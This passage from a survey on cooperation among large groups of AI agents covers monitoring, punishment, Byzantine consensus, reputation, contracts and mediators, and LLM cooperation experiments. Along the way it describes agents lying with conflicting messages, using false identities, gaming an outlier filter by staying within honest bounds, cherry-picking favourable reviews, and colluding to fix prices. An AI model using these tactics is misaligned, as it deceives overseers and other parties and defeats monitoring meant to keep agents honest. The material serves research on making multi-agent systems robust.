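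The paper's main result is that when monitoring gets harder, the operator should shrink the team and keep the bonus the same. If the variance is proportional to n^γ, with γ above 1, the bonus at the best team size is q(γ − 1)/γ, which doesn't depend on the level of noise, the agents' aversion to risk or the cost of effort. In the example, γ is 2, so the bonus is q/2. If the variance doubles, the operator should cut the team from ten to about seven.

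Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI system and can use resources to reduce the noise. The operator can't see how hard the supervisor works, so it also ties the supervisor's pay to the team's measured output. The supervisor's bonus is b√(n/2), which is twice a worker's bonus in a team of eight and five times a worker's in a team of fifty. When γ is 2, the formulas imply that hiring a supervisor raises profit only if it more than doubles the best team size.

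These results come from equations and numerical simulations, not tests on real agents. They also depend heavily on the assumption about noise. If the errors in measuring each agent were independent, their variance would grow only in proportion to n, and adding agents would never reduce profit. The model allows for a lazy supervisor, but not for one that lies about what it saw or takes bribes from the workers.

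### Who pays for punishment

When agents punish one another without an operator, each has an incentive to leave the burden to the others. An agent that cooperates but does not help punish defectors is called a *second-order free rider*.

In the public goods game with ten agents and r = 3, an agent gains 0.7 by keeping its unit. Suppose each of the other nine can fine a defector 0.1 by giving up 0.05 of its own. If all nine do so, the defector loses 0.9, which is more than it gained. Any one of the nine could save 0.05 by not punishing. Two could stop without harm, since the remaining fines would still total 0.7, but if a third stops, the fines fall to 0.6 and an agent does better by defecting than by contributing.

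This arrangement is *peer punishment*, in which individuals punish defectors at their own expense after a breach. In *pool punishment*, they pay in advance into a fund that does the punishing. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in a mathematical model where individuals tend to copy those who earn more. When the fund punished only defectors, peer punishment prevailed, because members of the fund kept paying even when there was nobody to punish. When the fund also punished those who had not paid into it, pool punishment prevailed and remained stable.

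Pool punishment was more stable because members can see at once who hasn't contributed to the fund. When punishment is left to individuals, a free rider looks the same as a punisher until someone defects. But a fund requires everyone to contribute in every round, even when nobody breaks a rule. If a thousand AI agents shared 50 audits per round, at 2,000 tokens per audit, each agent would contribute 100 tokens per round. Members must also trust whoever runs the fund with their deposits. Sellers could use the same arrangement to fix prices, with the fund fining any member that undercut the rest.

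### Cheap new identities

An agent that can abandon its identity need never pay more than the price of a new one. If a new identity costs s, the deterrence condition becomes

p × (the smaller of F and s) ≥ g.

With a 5% chance of detection, the loss an agent actually suffers when caught (s) must be at least 20 times its gain from the breach (g) to deter it, however large the official penalty is. If agents can freely create new identities, no penalty works, even if the operator catches every breach, because an agent can abandon the penalized identity.

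When agents can cheat and return under a new name, the obvious response is to distrust every newcomer. Friedman and Resnick analysed this response in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a model in which players meet random partners and can change their names at any time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers must accept poor treatment until they have established themselves, because a player that cheats and changes its name has to go through that treatment again. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

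They also considered charging an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers immediately but keeps out those who would gain little from joining. They considered a free identity as well, which each person could obtain only once and which would use encryption to keep the person's name private. For AI agents, binding IDs to legal identities would serve much the same purpose, because a thousand instances with one owner would then share a single record of breaches. Such a record encourages cooperation, through reputation, between agents that deal with one another repeatedly.

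When identities are easy to create, someone can also use false ones to outvote a group. Creating many false identities to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. This matters whenever agents vote on which version of events is true.

### Agreeing on one record

Agents from different companies may not trust any one company to keep the log of their actions. Each agent can keep its own copy instead, but a dishonest agent might then send different versions of an entry to different agents. Computer scientists call an agent that may behave in any way, including lying, *Byzantine*. The problem is to make all honest agents record the same entries in the same order even if up to f of the n agents are Byzantine.

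A group of n agents, up to f of them dishonest, can agree on the entries in a shared record only if n is at least 3f + 1, under the usual assumption that messages may arrive late. Since f agents may never reply, the others can't wait for more than n − f votes before accepting an entry. Any two groups of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. The two groups can't approve conflicting entries if at least one shared member is honest, because an honest agent votes for only one version. All f dishonest agents could be in the overlap, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means that n must be greater than 3f.

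Ten agents can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, and a thousand can tolerate 333. An attacker facing a thousand honest agents could defeat the scheme by registering 500 false identities. The bound also assumes that most agents don't fail together. If all thousand run on the same model and one misleading message deceives them all, f could be a thousand.

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) tested such a log with ten members, three of which could be faulty, and required seven approvals for each entry. In all 50 trials in which a member signed two versions of an entry, every honest member detected it and none accepted a conflicting record. The median time to agree on an entry was 5.5 milliseconds. Two signed versions of the same entry prove who cheated, so this kind of breach can be attributed without further investigation.

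The number of messages depends on how the agents vote. In the classic design, from Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), every agent sends its vote to every other agent, so a thousand agents send 999,000 messages per round of voting. In a leader-based design such as HotStuff (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2019), agents send their votes to a leader, which combines them into one short certificate and sends it to everyone. This takes 1,998 messages per round for a thousand agents, and the total grows in proportion to the number of agents.

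The saving disappears if the leaders are faulty. The agents then have to replace one leader after another, and with 333 bad leaders in a row they would send about 667,000 messages before finishing a round under an honest one. Some such increase is unavoidable for methods that don't use randomness. Dolev and Reischuk proved in 1985 that, in the worst case, these methods must send at least roughly f²/4 messages, or about 28,000 when f is 333. This is because if an agent hears from only a few others, all of them may be faulty and may leave it without the decision.

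A smaller group could keep the log for everyone else. Ten keepers who all vote with one another send 90 messages per round, and informing the other agents takes about a thousand more. The risk is that four or more of the ten keepers are faulty, which is too many. If the keepers are chosen at random from the thousand agents and 10% of those agents are faulty, the chance of this is about 1%. If 30% are faulty, the chance is 35%.

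### Can language-model agents reach agreement themselves?

Agreement methods normally run as software that follows fixed rules. In two tests published in 2026, language models were unreliable at reaching agreement by talking to one another.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. In each of up to 50 rounds, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

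Most failed groups ran out of time before agreeing. The stronger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, even though every agent was honest. Adding real Byzantine agents lowered it further, again mainly by preventing agreement rather than steering the group to a false value. These agents couldn't send different messages to different recipients, so they were less dangerous than the Byzantine agents the theory allows for.

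Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar test with fifteen honest agents and a varying number of Byzantine ones. Groups often failed to agree even when n was well above the bound of 3f + 1. In one set of ten trials with two Byzantine agents, the group agreed only once. Some method will work when the bound is met, but agents following a prompt won't necessarily find it.

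Both tests used small models, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in the first and a Llama model with 3 billion in the second. Without Byzantine agents, the larger Qwen3 model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so the most capable current models may do much better.

A simple filter written in code made up for most of the weakness in the second test. It removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before an agent saw the others' proposals. Agreement rose to about 100%, and it stayed there when Anand and Pappas set f to six, although there were four or fewer Byzantine agents. The Byzantine agents didn't know about the filter and kept proposing extreme numbers, which it was certain to remove. An agent that knew about the filter could have gotten its proposals through by keeping them within the honest agents' range.

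## Repeated dealings and reputation

Agents that expect to deal with one another again can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate with it next time, without needing an operator to step in. This works only if they value their future dealings enough and can tell who defected. When agents keep changing partners, news of a defection must also reach the defector's later partners.

### When future dealings outweigh a quick gain

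Suppose that after each minute, the two agents sharing a network link have a probability δ (delta) of sharing it for another. Under a rule that game theorists call *grim trigger*, both agents hold back until either one defects, and from then on both send at full rate.

An agent that defects gains one job now (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later minute (2 instead of 3). The expected number of later minutes is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating does at least as well as defecting if this is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least 1/2. But if both agents know which minute will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Both will defect then whatever happened earlier, so the threat of defection can't deter them from defecting in the minute before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier minute, so they never cooperate.

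In the public goods game, grim trigger means that all n agents contribute until one of them keeps its unit, after which nobody contributes again. A defector gains 1 − r/n once, then loses r − 1 in every later round. Contributing is the better choice if

(r − 1) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − r/n, or equivalently δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

With r = 3, the least δ that sustains cooperation is 0.11 for four agents and 0.33 for a hundred. As the group grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r, or one third. So when r is fixed, large numbers alone don't destroy cooperation. A defector never gains more than the one unit it keeps, and it loses two units in each round without cooperation, whatever the size of the group. Wolitzky (2022) likewise points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, that in repeated games generally, the patience required need not rise with the size of the group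 if everyone sees every action.

For a shared code library where each contribution is worth 0.3 to every agent, r grows with n, and the threshold falls from 0.26 for ten agents to 0.02 for a hundred.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation an equilibrium, but a group may still not cooperate, because keeping every unit forever is an equilibrium too. The derivation also assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

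### What errors do to large groups

Suppose an agent that means to contribute fails to do so 1% of the time, perhaps because it crashes or a message arrives late. The chance that all n agents get through a round without an error is 0.99ⁿ. Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation permanently, so cooperation survives into the next round with probability δ × 0.99ⁿ. This product, instead of δ alone, has to reach the threshold.

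| Agents (n) | Least δ without errors | Chance of a round without error | Least δ with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 96% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 90% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 37% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.004% | none |

With r = 3, grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation among more than 111 agents, however patient they are. In a group that large, some agent's error will soon end cooperation anyway, so a defector loses too little to be deterred.

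A group could tolerate some failures and end cooperation only when they exceed a cut-off. Suppose that in a group of a thousand, about ten agents fail by accident each round, and cooperation ends when more than 15 fail. A deliberate defection then matters only if exactly 15 other agents have failed, which happens in about 3% of rounds. The threat of ending cooperation deters defection only if agents expect about 50 more rounds, but accidents alone will end cooperation after about 21 rounds on average. With ten thousand agents, even the best cut-off deters defection only if they expect more than ten million further rounds. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove that the patience required grows exponentially with the number of players when some noise affects each player independently and punishment falls on the whole group.

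The evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had reached a similar conclusion in 1988, arguing that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups, even when their members interact repeatedly. If reciprocators cooperate only when everyone else in their group does, a single defector is enough to stop them, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. When 90% of a population are reciprocators, the chance that all of an agent's partners are reciprocators is 73% in a group of four, 39% in a group of ten and 0.003% in a group of a hundred. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) still described existing models as making cooperation among nonrelatives stable only in small groups.

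*Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* questions this consensus's assumption that individuals either cooperate fully or defect fully. An agent on a shared link can cooperate partially, for example by cutting its traffic by a third when others stop limiting theirs. A developer can also give the same rule to a thousand AI agents at once, so reciprocity doesn't have to spread from a few individuals as it would in an evolving population. Neither point removes the problem of errors under an all-or-nothing rule.

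### How much information a large group needs

The alternative to punishing everyone is to punish only the agent that defected, which requires information about individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information available by its *channel capacity*, C. This is the most that a public signal can reveal in one round about what the agents did. A signal with two possible values, such as "congested" or "clear", carries at most one bit. In their model, independent noise affects every player's action, and they prove two results about how patience, group size and information must relate:

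- If (1 − δ)n/C is large, cooperation is impossible. In every equilibrium, the players act on average almost as if there were no future.
- If (1 − δ)n·log(n)/C is close to zero, cooperation can be an equilibrium, for example when random audits reveal each player's action with the same probability.

The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so C/(1 − δ) is roughly the information a group can collect in its remaining rounds. Cooperation is impossible if that amount is much smaller than the number of agents. A thousand agents that see only whether their link is congested therefore need to expect on the order of a thousand more rounds. Without noise, one bit would be enough for a group of any size, because a single defection would always change the signal.

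If the server instead publishes a separate request count for every agent, C grows in proportion to n, and patient agents can cooperate in a group of any size. Auditing a fixed share of the agents each round works almost as well, because the required patience rises at most with the logarithm of n, which only doubles as n goes from a thousand to a million.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that relies on individual monitoring is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel. It organises more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90% of Canadian maple syrup. The federation monitors each member's sales and can impose fines, impound syrup and ultimately have farms seized. Members obey because they fear these penalties, and there is little sign that they worry about starting a price war.

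### Cooperation among changing partners

In a large market, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. Suppose n agents pair up at random each round to play the two-agent bandwidth game, and each punishes only those that have defected against it. An agent that defects gains one job now and loses one job each time it meets that partner again, which happens once every n − 1 rounds on average. In a group of a thousand, the threat of punishment deters defection only if agents expect at least 999 more rounds.

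Under *community enforcement*, third parties help punish defectors, so cooperation requires less patience. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can survive even when each agent knows only its own experience. Under a *contagion* rule, an agent cooperates until someone defects against it, and then defects against everyone it meets. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection spreads through a thousand agents within a few dozen rounds at most and eventually harms the agent that started it. Wolitzky reports that contagion works if the expected number of rounds is large compared with the logarithm of the number of agents.

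An agent that has just met a defector may prefer to break the rule and keep cooperating, so that defection spreads more slowly. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder, for example by having the whole population restart cooperation from time to time. He showed that cooperation then survives small amounts of noise. Wolitzky cautions that the result holds for a population of fixed size as errors become very rare. It doesn't cover a population that keeps growing while each agent's error rate stays the same.

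Contagion also fails if a few agents always defect, as a faulty or hijacked AI agent might. Wolitzky describes a theorem about anonymous populations in which each player has a small, fixed chance of being a permanent defector. If the population is large enough, cooperation collapses in every equilibrium, however patient the players are. One additional defector hardly changes how the population behaves, so an agent loses almost nothing by becoming one. Recognising partners helps only when each pair meets often. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) found a similar problem with public goods. If some players never contribute, a large population cannot sustain voluntary contributions even by rewarding contributors, though penalising non-contributors can make contributions possible.

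Gossip can restore cooperation when agents recognise one another. If partners exchange opinions of everyone else before they act, the required patience again grows only with the logarithm of n. However, the amount of communication grows with the square of n. In a group of a thousand, each round has 500 meetings, and both partners in each meeting pass on 998 opinions. That makes 998,000 opinions a round, or about 5 million tokens at five tokens per opinion.

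### What a reputation record must contain

A shared register can replace most of this gossip. *Reputation* is information about an agent's past conduct that its future partners can see, and it can be as simple as a "good" or "bad" label. Kandori proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label and the community updates the labels systematically. The register holds one label per agent. Each pair reads and updates two labels, so the work per agent stays constant as the group grows.

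The simplest label is an *image score*, which rises when an agent helps someone and falls when it refuses. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which helping only those with good scores deters agents that never help:

qb > c,

where b is the benefit of help to the recipient, c is its cost to the giver and q is the chance of knowing the recipient's score. If help is worth twice what it costs, agents must know the score in more than half of their meetings. Without a register, q tends to fall as the group grows. An agent that can keep track of only a hundred others knows about 10% of its partners in a group of a thousand, so help would have to be worth more than ten times its cost.

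An image score is a *first-order* record, meaning that it depends only on an agent's own actions. It therefore doesn't distinguish a justified refusal to help a defector from an unprovoked refusal. Suppose each defection on an agent's record loses the agent L jobs in later dealings. In the bandwidth game, defecting gains one job whatever the partner does, so the agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if L is at least 1, and it will punish a defector only if L is at most 1. Both are true only if L is exactly 1, and the agent is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

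Agents can avoid this difficulty if they can refuse a deal. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate doesn't want to refuse, so refusals on its record don't suggest that it has exploited anyone. Wolitzky reports that first-order records can then sustain cooperation.

A *second-order* record also includes what the partner did. Under a simple rule that Wolitzky describes, an agent's record stays good as long as both sides cooperated or both defected in each of its past meetings. Two agents with good records cooperate, and every other pair defects. An agent can therefore punish a partner with a bad record without damaging its own, because both of them defect. But if an agent defects against a partner that cooperates, both get bad records.

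A higher-order record can avoid that by including the partner's reputation at the time. Vallinder and Hughes note that eight rules of this kind, using only the labels "good" and "bad", can keep cooperation stable. All eight let an agent refuse to help someone with a bad reputation while keeping its own good one.

Higher-order labels are difficult to check because each one depends on the two labels that the agent and its partner had before their last meeting, and each of those depends on two earlier ones. Going back ten meetings can mean checking about a thousand labels. Agents that trust the register need to read only the latest label, which is a reason to keep the register in a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

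Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when they see only a few of a partner's past actions. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied this case in a population where some players are committed to fixed behaviour. The committed players break earlier schemes for sustaining cooperation, but a different combination of strategies can sustain it in a range of settings.

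### False reports and missing records

A rating is useful only if the agent giving it has a reason to be honest. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, a buyer who had been cheated might not complain for fear of a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites evidence of such retaliation from 2006 and 2007. Sellers often rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay prevented this retaliation by moving to a system that rated only sellers.

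An agent can also mislead its partners with true reports by showing only the favourable ones. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) analyses players that choose which past signals to show. If they live long enough, they almost never cooperate in any equilibrium, because a long-lived player can collect many good signals and show only those. An AI agent that chooses which customer reviews to show could do the same, so the register has to show complete records or choose the sample itself.

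Even a complete record is of little use where agents can easily create new identities. An owner can also have false identities praise one another or accuse a rival. Checking that a report refers to a real transaction doesn't prevent this if the same owner controls both sides of the transaction.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents could develop cooperation through reputation. Twelve agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource, met in random pairs over 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its units, and its partner received twice that amount. The giver saw information about the partner's past conduct. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't repay each other directly. They also didn't know how many rounds there would be.

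After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and this continued for ten generations. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than groups using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those using GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups used this option to raise their scores further. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders, while the GPT-4o groups became more distrustful.

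These were 2024 models, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies the first agents happened to write. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes another limitation, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged. New agents may have tended to shift their strategies in one direction regardless of which agents survived, so the experiment doesn't prove that selection for high earnings produced the cooperation. The 2026 study adds a neutral condition to its own market experiment to separate the two effects.

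Newer experiments suggest that models respond to reputation in different ways. *SODE* (2026) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Both cooperated more with partners that had higher public scores, but the reasoning models distinguished more sharply between good and bad reputations. Without reputation information, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%.

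*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip among self-interested agents. Its system, ALIGN, lets agents write open-ended messages about one another and use them to decide whom to trust. ALIGN consistently increased cooperation, and the agents identified and shut out defectors, including malicious newcomers. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives, while chat models often cooperated even when it was against their interests.

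Models that reason less cooperated too readily in the gossip experiment, but in *SODE* they cooperated much less than the reasoning models when they knew nothing about their partners' reputations. An agent's willingness to cooperate in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat strangers in another. The more consistent finding is that stronger reasoners adjust their cooperation more closely to their partner's record or their own incentives, so the accuracy of that record matters more.

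## Contracts, mediators and agents that can read one another

Contracts and mediators can produce cooperation even in a single encounter, because they change what an agent gets by defecting now. The threat of losing future partners can restrain only agents that expect further dealings.

### A contract that fines defection

A *contract* binds agents to pay one another amounts that depend on what each of them does. Suppose the two agents on the shared network link agree that each will pay the other the value of 2 jobs if it sends at full rate. The table shows the jobs each agent finishes per minute, adjusted for these payments.

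| | B holds back | B sends at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A sends at full rate** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by sending at full rate. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back, and neither is fined. Any fine above 1 job produces this equilibrium, since defecting gains an agent exactly 1 job.

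The agents also need a reason to sign. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, an agent that refuses returns both to the original game, where each finishes 2 jobs. An agent that signs therefore finishes 1 more job if the other also signs, and is no worse off if the other refuses. But both refusing is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can bring the contract into effect by signing alone.

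Mutual consent matters in contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments that each player promises unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents also need something to pay with, and a payment may be worth less to the agent that receives it than to the agent that makes it.

In the public goods game, the fine never needs to be more than the unit an agent keeps, however large the group. Keeping the unit gains the agent 1 − r/n whatever the others do, so a fine slightly above that amount, shared among the other agents, makes contributing the best choice. With r = 3, the fine has to exceed 0.7 for ten agents and 0.997 for a thousand.

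### A mediator that acts for those who delegate

A *mediator* is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, under a policy published in advance. Each agent can still act for itself. For example, a mediator for the network link might announce that it will hold back traffic for both agents if both delegate, but will send one agent's traffic at full rate if only that agent delegates.

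| | B delegates | B holds back | B sends at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A sends at full rate** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

For A, delegating is never worse than sending at full rate, and it is better if B delegates too (3 instead of 2). It is therefore an equilibrium for both to delegate. A can delegate without trusting B, because the mediator holds back A's traffic only when it also controls B's. The agents make no payments, and nobody has to check afterwards whether they kept their word.

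A mediator that cooperates only if every agent delegates becomes fragile as the number of agents grows. Each agent still prefers to delegate, since its refusal would end cooperation for everyone. But rare errors add up, as they do under grim trigger. If each of a hundred agents independently fails to delegate 1% of the time, all of them delegate in only 37% of rounds.

With a lower threshold, cooperation can survive some absences, but agents do better by staying out. In the public goods game with ten agents and r = 3, suppose the mediator contributes for its delegates if at least eight agents delegate. If exactly eight do, each of them gets 2.4, and the two outsiders get 3.4 each. No delegate wants to leave, because the mediator would then contribute for nobody and everyone would get 1. No outsider wants to join either. Every agent would therefore rather be one of the two outsiders, and a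 contract that takes effect after eight signatures has the same problem.

### How language models used these devices

*CoopEval* compares contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using the same language models and games for each. It first proves that if every player in a one-shot game strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium, a contract or a mediator can make that outcome an equilibrium. If the game is likely enough to continue, repetition can do the same, and so can reputation that includes partners' past partners.

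For each mechanism, the proof has all agents do their part in the preferred outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. The mediator carries out this plan for the agents that delegate to it. The contract lets each agent that does its part collect a payment from every other agent, large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will find this equilibrium, and universal defection also remains an equilibrium in the games tested.

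Tewolde and colleagues then tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**: the two-player game with the same structure as the bandwidth example.
- **Public goods game**: three players, with r = 1.5.
- **Traveller's dilemma**: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes business from the other, so each has a reason to undercut.
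- **Trust game**: one player decides whether to invest more with another, who can share the returns or keep them.

For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and voted on all the proposals, and the agents then played under the winner. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it. In the repeated and reputation games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw up to three rounds of history. The tests ran every combination of models three times for most mechanisms and produced more than 50,000 decisions.

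In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game columns show the published average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma (2 players) | Public goods (3 players) | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | not measured |
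| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always defected. The mechanisms' results differed widely, although the theorem gives nearly all of them the same guarantee. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can understand what has changed and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Adding the histories of earlier partners, which the theory requires, lowered the score.

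The agents were fairly good at writing contract terms. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. Weaker models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble using a good mediator and often failed to delegate to the winning one. Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts did better than mediators in mixed groups.

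Contracts can also divide the gains very unevenly. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This problem usually disappeared as the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

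The last column of the table shows what happens when users switch to models that earn more. The simulation starts with equal shares of all six models and runs for 1,000 steps, during which models with higher payoffs gain share. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out and the little cooperation there was disappears too. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population becomes almost fully cooperative. The simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so it doesn't test whether a new agent could learn to exploit a mechanism.

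Tewolde warns that the scores apply only to the particular implementations tested. Contracts and mediators may have benefited from the proposal and voting stages, while the reputation tests gave agents no shared norm for interpreting what they saw. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

A more serious limitation for large groups is that *CoopEval* does not test scale, since none of its games has more than three players. Its results suggest that a third player can matter. Repetition scored less than half as much in the three-player public goods game as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and mediation fell from 0.83 to 0.47, while contracts did not fall. The comparison is fairer because cooperating in either game gives the others twice what the cooperator gives up. But the prompt listed every outcome for the prisoner's dilemma and gave only a formula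 for public goods, which may explain part of the difference.

### How large an agreement among n agents is

A contract can specify a payment for every combination of actions, which takes 2ⁿ entries for n agents with two actions each. If the terms depend only on how many agents cooperate, the contract needs just n + 1 entries, one for each number from 0 to n. The last column shows the number of readings when each of n agents writes a proposal and everyone reads them all.

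| Agents (n) | One entry per combination | One entry per number of cooperators | Readings of n proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 100 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 101 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,001 | 1,000,000 |

*CoopEval* used short formats for contracts and mediators. A contract gave one number per action, so a contract in the public goods game had two numbers regardless of how many agents played. A mediator's policy had one entry for each possible number of delegates, so with n agents it had n entries. If a thousand agents each proposed a policy and read all the others, they would read about a billion entries in total.

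A group could reduce the number of readings by having ten randomly chosen agents write the proposals. A thousand agents would then make 10,000 readings instead of a million. In the experiment, one well-designed proposal was often enough to establish cooperation, which gives some support for this approach. Dropping the vote too would be a mistake, because if several similar proposals stayed open at once, the agents would have to coordinate on which one to join.

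Rules based only on the number of cooperators treat all agents alike. If 500 agents send little traffic and 500 send a lot, the terms may have to depend on how many of each kind cooperate, which takes 501 × 501 = 251,001 entries. The more the agents differ, the closer the agreement comes to needing an entry for every combination of the agents' choices.

Agents may also have to communicate a great deal just to find a stable arrangement. Hart and Mansour studied this in 2010 for *uncoupled* agents, which each know only their own payoffs. According to *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), they proved that the communication needed to find an exact *Nash equilibrium*, the ordinary kind in which agents choose independently, grows exponentially with n. No uncoupled method of adjusting to one another's play can be sure of reaching one much faster. This is because each agent's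 private payoff table has 2ⁿ entries, and in the hardest games the others need to learn a great deal about it.

A *correlated equilibrium* requires much less communication. Suppose two agents share a test server, and both their jobs fail if they submit at the same time. A scheduler picks one agent at random, tells it to submit and tells the other to wait. Neither agent gains by disobeying if the other obeys. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) reports that Hart and Mansour showed uncoupled agents can reach a correlated equilibrium with communication that grows only polynomially. For example, doubling the number of agents, n, always multiplies n³ by eight, whereas going from ten agents to twenty multiplies the exponential 2ⁿ by 1,024.

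*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) relates this gap to a mathematical difference. Correlated equilibria are solutions of linear inequalities, while Nash equilibria are fixed points of nonlinear functions, which are much harder to find. Agents don't need a scheduler to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) explains that they can learn one quickly by following rules that keep their regret over past choices low.

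These are worst-case results over all games, and many games are easier. In the public goods game, for example, every agent can immediately see that keeping its unit is the only equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium does not solve a social dilemma. An agent told to hold back on the network link still gains a job by sending at full rate, so the scheduler's advice would need a contract to enforce it.

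### Who enforces the contract and runs the mediator

A contract that relies on fines needs someone who can collect them, and a mediator works only if it controls the actions of the agents that delegate to it. Anyone with that much power could perhaps order the agents to cooperate, which would make contracts and mediators another form of suppression.

The power they need is narrower, however. To enforce the bandwidth contract, the server could take a deposit worth 2 jobs from each agent that signs, then return it or pay it out according to the traffic log. It would need to control the deposits but not the agents, and it wouldn't need to know what the agents wanted. Each agent makes one deposit, so the work per agent doesn't grow with the size of the group. If the server checks only some of the traffic, the deposit has to be larger, as with any sanction.

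A mediator needs only the right to act for those who delegate to it, and an agent that dislikes the published policy can decline to delegate. But a mediator for a thousand agents is a single point of failure, since anyone who takes it over can act for all of them. Publishing the policy lets the delegates notice when the mediator breaks it, though usually only afterward. They could instead run the policy as a *smart contract*, a program that executes on a shared ledger. This leaves the operator no discretion, but the group has to exchange messages to keep the ledger consistent.

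The objection is strongest where agents have no enforcer they all trust. Agents can still use repetition there, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that it relies on no commitments. Repetition scored much lower than contracts in the mixed population, but almost as high after selection.

### Agents that read each other's code

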